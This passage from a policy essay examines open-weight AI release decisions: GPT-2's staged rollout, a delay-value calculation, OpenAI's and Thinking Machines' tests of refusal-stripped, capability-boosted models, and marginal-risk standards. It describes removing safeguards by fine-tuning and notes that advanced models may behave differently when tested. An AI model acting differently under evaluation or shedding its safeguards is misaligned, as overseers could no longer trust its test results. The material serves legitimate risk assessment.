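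Casper and colleagues similarly find that, in the studies they review, filtering out a whole field of science or engineering worked better than filtering out a tendency or a very narrow topic. Results also depend on the implementation, and they report that one was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. Developers seldom disclose how much they removed, so outsiders have trouble telling why one filter works and another fails.

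This approach works poorly for hacking. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code, follow how data moves through a program and notice where the programmer made a mistake, and it learns to do all of this from ordinary programming texts. A developer could remove explicit guides to breaking into computers, but taking away the underlying skill would also require removing much of the programming material, which would ruin the model for writing and repairing software.

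AISI names offensive hacking as a subject that developers could filter, but gives no evidence that filtering it works. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. A model's ability to use information supplied to it is probably also a bigger problem for hacking than for biology, because someone attacking a program can often give the model the program's code and manual, which contain the specific facts it needs.

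Filtering is therefore most promising in biology, where a defence can take years to deploy and delaying release by a few weeks would achieve little. Developers have no comparable safeguard against hacking to build into the weights, so protection after release depends much more on which vulnerabilities defenders fix beforehand.

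## GPT-2's staged release in 2019 and what a delay can buy

Delaying the release of a model's weights can reduce harm by keeping hosted safeguards in force for longer and giving other people time to prepare. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, for nine months. The company found little sign of the misuse it feared, and two students published a copy of the model before OpenAI published the original. A simple calculation suggests that a two-week delay prevents very little harm unless defenders use it well, and that a long delay stops helping once a rival publishes an equally capable model.

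### Four models in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write a page of coherent prose, though it often needed several attempts and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

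OpenAI called this decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI changed its position to gradual release only in May. It then published a second size of the model and shared the two largest with selected partners.

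| Published in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not scored |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey in which people rated news articles written by each model.

OpenAI did not offer the full model as a public service during the delay. Only its partners had access, though a few news outlets tried a demo. The delay therefore prevented almost everyone from using the model, whereas safeguards on a hosted service are meant to stop only abusers.

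### What OpenAI and its partners studied

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give two purposes for the delay. OpenAI wanted to study each model size before publishing the next, and it wanted researchers and the public to get used to machine-written text. Four research institutions became partners. They had to report every four weeks and submit papers for a safety review before publication. Each agreement took long negotiation, and every extra partner made a leak more likely.

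At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed news articles written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples for that test, whereas the later survey, which produced the scores in the table, used an automated process. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the half-sized one, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to publish it. But staging makes each step look small, and the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the one OpenAI had published in May.

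Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated that a practical system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. On a site with a million genuine posts a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of them would flag 50,000. OpenAI concluded that websites would also need other clues, such as how fast an account writes.

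Some of this preparation did not require the weights. In May, OpenAI published a large collection of text written by all four models, so outsiders could build detectors for the full model before they could run it. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector based on a model not designed to write text did better than a detector of the same size based on GPT-2. That weakens the argument, common at the time, that defenders needed the model itself.

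OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found some people discussing misuse, but they had little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, so publicity around the decision may have attracted some of the interest. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it could say little about governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

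### Copies and critics

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size in June and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His *Addendum* describes the copy as significantly worse than the original.

Two master's students at Brown University released a replica of GPT-2 in August 2019. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students had no experience with language models. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model whose developers had chosen a staged release, and got results close to GPT-2's on most tests. They argued that withholding the model made little sense if so many people could build it.

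Other developers had released larger models by November. OpenAI finished its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

A day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that language researchers had reacted mostly negatively to its release policy. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wanted academics to have the full model. It complained that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them, and had prevented independent researchers from studying them.

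The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter from February 2019, used Photoshop as a comparison, arguing that society had coped with easy photo editing because everyone knew about it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that access to AI is not good in itself and that what people use it for increasingly matters. The Photoshop argument supports making people aware of a technology, which OpenAI's announcement and published samples also did.

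Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic, has since accepted part of the criticism. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, writes that all the misuses OpenAI listed eventually happened, but mostly with much better models released far later. The misuses became common once simple interfaces made the technology easy to use. OpenAI had imagined what a group as skilled as itself might do, and few such groups exist. Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Nobody can test that, but the full title of the Brown post, which ends with "Because You Can Too", is consistent with it.

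People who worked at OpenAI still disagree about the lesson of GPT-2's staged release. In March 2025, the company wrote that it had treated the model with "outsized caution". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, objected. He said OpenAI had shared lessons at each step and many security experts had thanked it. He worried that the company now expected overwhelming evidence of danger before it would slow down.

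GPT-2 turned out to be less dangerous than OpenAI feared, but the company could not have known this in February 2019. The lack of visible misuse during the nine-month rollout is limited evidence about the full model, because the public had only smaller versions for most of that time. Even so, the delay probably prevented little harm. It mostly produced a template for sharing models with researchers, some knowledge about detecting generated text, and a precedent for staged release.

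### A simple calculation

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. It compares a delayed release with publishing the weights immediately, and uses five quantities:

- *h* is the harm per month when the model is available without safeguards.
- *e* is the share of that harm that hosted safeguards prevent.
- *T* is the release delay in months.
- *H* is the number of months for which the capability matters. After that, defences or newer models have made it irrelevant.
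- *r* is the share of later harm that people remove by preparing during the delay.

Immediate release causes harm of *hH*. With a delay, some harm gets past the hosted safeguards, which adds up to (1 − *e*)*hT*. After publication, preparation reduces the harm in the remaining months to (1 − *r*)*h*(*H* − *T*). Subtracting both from *hH* gives:

harm avoided = *ehT* + *rh*(*H* − *T*)

The first term is the effect of the safeguards, and the second is the effect of preparation. Suppose *h* is 10 units of harm per month, *e* is 0.9 and *H* is 24 months. Immediate release then causes 240 units of harm.

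| Policy | Harm avoided without preparation (*r* = 0) | Harm avoided with preparation (*r* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish after two weeks (*T* = 0.5) | 4.5 | 51.5 |
| Publish after six months (*T* = 6) | 54 | 90 |
| Host permanently (*T* = 24) | 216 | 216 |

If no one uses the time to prepare, a two-week delay in releasing the weights avoids about 2% of the harm that permanent hosting would avoid. The safeguards are equally good in both cases, but with the delay they operate for only two weeks out of 104.

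If the developer improves its safeguards enough to raise *e* from 0.9 to 0.99, only a tenth as much harm gets through. This avoids another 21.6 units of harm with permanent hosting, but only another 0.45 with a two-week delay. A developer who intends to publish the weights soon therefore gains little from improving the filters on its service.

Preparation matters much more than the safeguards. In a two-week delay, it only has to prevent about 2% of later harm to reduce harm as much as the safeguards do. If it prevented 20%, the two weeks would be nearly as useful as a six-month delay in which nobody prepared. The 20% figure is optimistic because most defences take longer than two weeks, but it may be possible where the defence is a software patch.

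### When a rival publishes first

The calculation so far treats the developer as the only source of the capability. Let *L* be the month in which someone else publishes the weights of an equally capable model. After that, an abuser can use the rival's model, and safeguards on the original service prevent little. The delay that counts is then the shorter of *T* and *L*:

harm avoided = *eh* × min(*T*, *L*) + *rh* × (*H* − min(*T*, *L*))

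If a rival publishes after six months and nobody has prepared, permanent hosting avoids 54 units instead of 216, the same as a six-month delay. With a lag of four to seven months, which AISI measured for hacking in mid-2026, permanent hosting would avoid between 36 and 63 units. A two-week delay still avoids 4.5 units, because it ends long before the rival catches up. If an equal model is already public, delaying avoids nothing.

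OpenGPT-2 appeared about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, so keeping the full GPT-2 private for nearly three more months probably prevented little, even if people had wanted to misuse it.

A developer rarely knows *L* in advance. Solaiman and colleagues write that OpenAI did not know before the announcement how soon others would publish similar models, and later had trouble finding out how far replication efforts had got. They recommend that AI companies discuss their publication plans with each other, because the effect of one release often depends on what other developers do.

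### How falling costs spread a capability

Rivals can usually catch up because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a short formula:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on computation for training. The function *f*ₕ gives the amount of computation that money buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance *p* the developer can get from it. Better chips improve *f*ₕ, and better training methods improve *f*ₐ.

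These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper to reach each year, so more organisations can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead. Dangerous capabilities are therefore likely to appear first at a few large developers and then spread to smaller ones.

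Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task halved every nine months. Together, those rates would halve the cost of training a model for that task about every six and a half months. The actual cost fell slightly faster, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

GPT-2 is now cheap to match. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that the original training took a week and cost about $43,000. By January 2026, he could train a higher-scoring model in three hours for about $73. The cost fell by a factor of roughly 600 in seven years, or 2.5 per year. Clark made a similar estimate in 2024 and concluded that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls this quickly.

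That conclusion is too strong for the newest models. Training them costs far more than training GPT-2 did, and the leading developers no longer publish many of their methods, so others cannot copy every improvement. A rival also needs skilled staff and data, which the cost of computing does not include. Falling costs make it very hard to contain a capability for many years, but they still leave a period in which only a few developers have it.

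Publishing weights ends that period immediately, because anyone who downloads the model gets its capabilities without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend giving the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers.

### Where the calculation can mislead

In the formula, harm is the same every month, but GPT-2's release suggests that harm can start low and grow as tools get easier to use. If monthly harm rises steadily from 0 to 20 units, the total is still 240 units, but a six-month delay without preparation avoids only 13.5 units instead of 54, because it covers the least harmful months.

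The opposite may be true of hacking. Suppose defenders start repairing their software when the hosted service launches, so harm falls steadily from 20 to 0. A two-week delay then avoids about 9 units of harm, twice as much as before, and a six-month delay avoids 94.5. These figures would be too high if defenders started only once the weights were public, because the delay would then only postpone the worst weeks.

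Some abusers can wait. A spammer loses two weeks of income when safeguards block the work, but someone planning a single attack may carry it out later. If half of the harm that the safeguards stop during a two-week delay happens after publication instead, the delay avoids 2.25 units rather than 4.5. Short delays are the easiest to wait out, especially when the developer announces the publication date, as Z.ai roughly did with GLM-5.3. During a six-month delay, more people will lose interest or run out of money, or the police may catch them.

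The value of 0.9 for *e* is also generous for skilled attackers, who have often got past hosted safeguards in tests. And a planned delay can end early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes how Stability AI launched its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and meant to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days. The paper notes that serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

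Finally, the formula leaves out the benefits people lose while they wait. Programmers and writers had built useful tools on the smaller versions of GPT-2 by the time the full model came out. A delay is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the loss of such uses, and a delay that provides only 2% of the possible benefit from safeguards may not justify even a small loss of useful applications.

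### Using the time: adaptation buffers

*r* is the least certain quantity because it depends on what people do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the leading models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". She defines it as a limited period in which people know what abusers will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen society's defences.

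Toner argues against trying to permanently prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. As costs fall, a government would have to watch ever more people and ever smaller computers, so its controls would become more intrusive and less effective. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces in its soil.

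She also argues that some action is needed. Against hacking, her suggestions include training the operators of power grids and other essential services, building the newest AI capabilities into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Against biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines. As a non-specialist, she offers these only as examples.

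*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a necessary addition to limits on models. Its framework covers measures that discourage harmful use, defend against it, and repair the damage afterwards. For AI-written phishing, these might include prosecuting scammers, requiring a second check before a bank transfer, and compensating victims. None of these measures depends on controlling the weights, so they would also work against misuse of a rival's model.

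Leading developers may be able to use their stronger models for defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that this works best while those models are well ahead of the ones abusers have. Some fields may favour the attacker even then. In biology, for instance, even a very capable model may not find a cure for an agent that a weaker model helped to design. Defensive systems may also need access to private networks or messages, which creates other problems.

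In the formula, *r* should include only the protection that people would not have achieved as quickly after an immediate release, so it is close to zero when defenders have no access to the model. GPT-2's partners had access, but the resulting detector was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

Toner acknowledges that a buffer may be too short, particularly if AI progresses so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. It could disappear overnight if someone found a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She proposes two ways to lengthen it. One is a limited delay before developers publish open equivalents of the leading models. The other is to predict dangerous capabilities earlier, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biological weapons. Defenders could then start preparing before the hosted launch, without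 anyone holding weights back for longer.

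## Testing a model without its safeguards before publishing it: gpt-oss and Inkling

Because anyone can strip the refusals from a published model, a developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI tested this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, as did Thinking Machines before publishing Inkling in July 2026. Both concluded that their models, even without refusals, added little to the risk that other open-weight models already posed. OpenAI's evidence was fairly good, but Thinking Machines published much less. Both companies also relied on a comparison with existing models, and a series of releases that each pass this test can still add up to a large increase in risk.

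The earlier calculation of a delay's value used *h* for the monthly harm from a model without safeguards. This kind of test roughly estimates *h*. If *h* is close to zero, hosted safeguards have little harm to prevent, so the developer gives up little protection by publishing the weights at once.

### Two postponements

OpenAI first planned to publish gpt-oss in June 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the release by at least a month because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. This delay was unrelated to safety.

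On 11 July, Altman again postponed the launch, which was due the following week, and gave no new date. He wrote that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He was cautious because, as Gizmodo quotes him, "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

OpenAI did not offer the model as a hosted service during those weeks. The wait gave the company more time to test, but people who defend computer networks or screen DNA orders could not try the model in the meantime.

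### How OpenAI looked for the worst case

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this tests only the released version, while a determined abuser will use an altered one. The researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

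They considered an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but lacked the means to build an equivalent model from scratch. This attacker is much stronger than those in most tampering studies.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and defines a "High" level of capability for each. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from High in that area and they doubted extra training would change that.

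OpenAI compared the modified model with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High. In biology, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to simulate misuse by someone who had got past o3's safeguards. It also compared the modified model with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### Results in biology and hacking

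The modified model did best in biology. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the team's other three tests.

| Biology test | Expert score for comparison | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against the open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher | No clear difference |
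| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Lower | Clearly better than all three |

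The first row shows why the released version is the wrong one to test. The released gpt-oss scored zero on those questions because it refused to answer them, but the modified version beat the experts.

Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser. The competing open-weight models had neither a browser nor extra training in these tests, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. The team tried to correct for this by including a DeepSeek-based research service that could search the web.

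SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that SecureBio found the model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

Training the model for hacking improved its performance very little. Its score on professional-level puzzles from security competitions rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without help. The original model had never refused a task in these tests, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly, misreading tool output, and giving up on promising approaches too early.

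An abuser can also try again after a failure. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws in private, but an intruder on a live network would probably set off alarms long before making that many attempts.

### The decision and the outside reviewers

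OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either subject, even after this training. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and decided it would not.

The answer to that second question changed while OpenAI was working on it. At first the main comparison was with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the modified gpt-oss generally outperformed in SecureBio's tests. Then two other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI added to the comparison and found competitive with its modified model. By this standard, gpt-oss looked less risky than it had a few weeks earlier, although it had not changed.

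Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent. For example, it added training on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the modified model's weakest area.

No outsider repeated the attempt to make the model dangerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to do so. That is plausible, but the reviewers' role was limited in other ways too. METR (2025) could propose only changes achievable by OpenAI within 14 working days, and did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's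 account before publication.

METR's main complaint was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which a model counts as High. The omission matters because the closed model o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, so the result on the fourth, on errors in laboratory procedures, seemed especially important. OpenAI replied that it had set the thresholds internally in advance, but did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot check how close gpt-oss came to the limit, although they can see that it scored below o3 on most tests.

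Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss for depending on a "moving target" and on internal rules without external oversight. They also report that hundreds of versions without the safeguards have appeared since the release. OpenAI had assumed this would happen, so those versions are not evidence that its test failed. The criticism about oversight is stronger, because the reviewers could only give advice. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

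### Inkling

On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines published Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that accepts text, images and sound. The company previewed a smaller version the same day but held back that version's weights until testing was complete, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. It published the smaller model's weights on 30 July.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test that the company's own staff ran on Inkling. They tested whether the model knew about weapons and hacking and could apply that knowledge, whether it complied with a wide range of harmful requests, and how it responded to harmful prompts in 17 languages. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

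Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI tested for capabilities relevant to hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break Thinking Machines' rules. Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable people, such as users at risk of suicide. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it. According to Thinking Machines, none found that Inkling would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models or, where relevant, that its safeguards were meaningfully weaker than theirs.

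The company also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

Ordinary ability tests support part of this conclusion. In Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Inkling scores 63.8% on a test of command-line tasks, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scores 82.7%. Someone who wanted to misuse a downloadable model for such tasks therefore had a more capable option in GLM-5.2.

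But Thinking Machines gives no scores for the versions trained to comply and, unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, describes no attempt to make them better at biology or hacking. Its evidence is therefore stronger for misuse by someone who only removes the refusals than by someone who also trains the model for a dangerous task. Willison (2026) notes in *Inkling* that the model card is much shorter than he expects from US AI companies. Thinking Machines' conclusion may well be right, but readers have less evidence with which to check it.

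The company did consider whether a model makes existing abilities easier to use, which capability scores can miss. For example, Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that the smaller Inkling scores within a point of the full model on a general index of ability. A compressed copy runs on one high-end chip instead of four, so more people can run it, even though it can do nothing new. The added risk was probably small, because DeepSeek had already published a model of similar size with the same score.

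### Why compare a release with existing models?

Both companies judged their releases largely by marginal risk. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way, counting any decrease in risk as well as any increase.

The approach is appealing because it compares publishing a model with what would happen otherwise. When a stronger model is already public, withholding a weaker one mostly denies it to the hospitals, researchers and small companies that would have used it. A developer who considered only whether a model could help someone cause harm would have to withhold almost every useful model.

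The standard requires more than comparing test scores. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step procedure from an influential paper by Kapoor and colleagues. The developer specifies the threat and examines both the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. It then presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states its assumptions and uncertainties.

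Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only test scores, so their study helps little with the two steps about defences. Thinking Machines argued briefly that defenders already face models at or above Inkling's level, which is true but does not show that defenders are coping. Tse and colleagues find that most current evaluations do not even compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

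### How small steps add up

The main objection is that every release can become part of the comparison for the next. Let *R*₀ be the risk from the open-weight models available today and *Rₙ* the risk after *n* further releases. The marginal risk of each release is the difference it makes:

*mₙ* = *Rₙ* − *Rₙ*₋₁

The total after *N* releases is then:

*R_N* = *R*₀ + *m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m_N*

A rule that limits each *m* does not limit their sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk today is 50, 100 would be intolerable, and developers may publish any model that adds no more than 5. Ten releases could raise the risk to 100 without breaking the rule. If six developers each published two such models a year, this would take ten months.

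Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call this a slippery slope and bad risk management. They consider it especially serious for open weights because a published model stays in the comparison permanently. Wallace and colleagues accept this criticism and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, since small increases over a series of releases could add up to High.

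Open-weight models have already improved at ordinary tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, gpt-oss scored 62.4% in August 2025 and Inkling scored 77.6% eleven months later, although the two companies ran the test separately. Neither company thought its model significantly advanced what open-weight models could do.

Open-weight models have become more dangerous too. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, no model could complete an attack on the simulated networks unaided. A year later, the safety non-profit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in those fields. "No worse than existing open-weight models" was therefore a much weaker assurance for Inkling than for gpt-oss.

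### Can the standard be repaired?

One reply is that a release raises the level only if the model can do more than those already available. On this view, Inkling contributed little because stronger open-weight models already existed. The reply is weaker for gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues thought it might add a small amount of new capability in biology.

It also assumes that abusers know about the most dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) doubt all three assumptions in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. A well-known model may attract abusers who had never heard of a more capable rival, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, even if every model is equally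 unsafe.

Williams and colleagues mainly examine a related practice, in which companies reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. They found that at least six of thirteen published company safety policies refer to risk relative to competitors' models. This practice can let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had more passenger deaths.

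Their legal comparison, which addresses the central issue in the dispute, involves a miner who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company can truthfully argue that the miner would have fallen ill even without its mine. Some courts would hold all of them liable anyway, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together.

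A LessWrong forum exchange titled *marginal risk is bs* shows how far the two measures can diverge. One writer argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each should account for at least a tenth of the total risk. Another replies with an example in which three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI capable of killing everyone, and there is a 10% chance that whichever gets there first has made it safe enough. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89%, and removing one developer lowers it only to about 86%. The second writer is right that one developer's marginal risk can be a tiny part of the total, but the example also shows that catastrophe could remain likely even if every developer passed a marginal risk test.

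A better reply is to add a fixed limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline that includes the riskiest AI models already available from one without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023. A comparison with the second baseline would have shown the whole rise from 50 to 100 in the example above. The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use, because their policies are inconsistent about it.

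OpenAI did have such a limit for gpt-oss, because the model also had to stay below High. This makes its case for publishing stronger than one based on rivals alone. However, the limit is not completely fixed, because OpenAI's policy allows it to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a High model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

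Thinking Machines based its published conclusion on the comparison with other open-weight models. It accepts that this was appropriate only because Inkling was not among the most capable models, and that its approach must change as its models improve. It has also proposed widening access in stages. Tse and colleagues would similarly reserve the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models. That would concentrate effort on the largest advances in capability but do little about a long series of small advances below that level.

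Raman and colleagues suggest setting limits well below real danger, for instance halfway to the level of a human expert, to leave a margin for errors in testing and later improvements by users. gpt-oss would probably have exceeded such a limit, since the modified version outscored strong experts on two of the four biology tests. Whether the limit would have been too strict depends on how well such tests predict success in a laboratory, which is still unclear. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish the weights of advanced models.

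### What a test before release can miss

A developer tests a model with the tools available at the time, but people can use the weights for years afterward. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with a fairly basic set of tools, and Wallace and colleagues cite research in which better software for planning and dividing up work improved results. OpenAI describes the model's hacking scores as probable lower bounds.

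More skilled or better-funded people might also get more out of the same model. The training data for hacking included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the team did not try to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. METR adds that a biology company could retrain the model at great expense for legitimate work and publish the result, and an abuser could then start from that version. The study excluded this case by design.

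Other dangers go unnoticed because nobody measures them. Most of the biology tests substituted harmless questions for dangerous ones, and none checked whether a person could carry out the work in a laboratory. Testing one model at a time also misses what several can do together. Tse and colleagues warn that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good test result may not reflect how a model behaves in real use. Removing the model's refusals does not necessarily solve that problem.

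Tse and colleagues propose agreeing in advance on changes that would trigger a new evaluation. But once the weights are public, a developer can use a worse result only to warn defenders and guide the next release. A developer who wants to be able to do more than that has to keep the weights private while later findings come in.

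## Claude Mythos Preview: how long before open models caught up

Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview private and did not sell public access when it announced the model in April 2026. The model was so good at hacking that the company gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme named Project Glasswing. This restriction could protect people only until another developer published weights with similar abilities, which took roughly four to seven months, depending on the test. In the meantime, defenders found software flaws much faster than they repaired them.

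### What the model could do, and who got it

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), reports that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in video-processing software, was 16 years old and sat in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

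DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models look for known security flaws, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results suggest a real advance in carrying out long attacks, but the evidence on finding flaws is less clear. According to notes on the website jc-aiwiki, the research group Epoch AI estimated in a June essay that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning flaws into working attacks. Epoch could not tell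 how much better the model was at finding flaws, because spending on the search had also risen.

Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at its launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain essential software. It expected other developers to match the model soon and wanted defenders to have a head start. In May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The software developer Simon Willison supported the decision to restrict access in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

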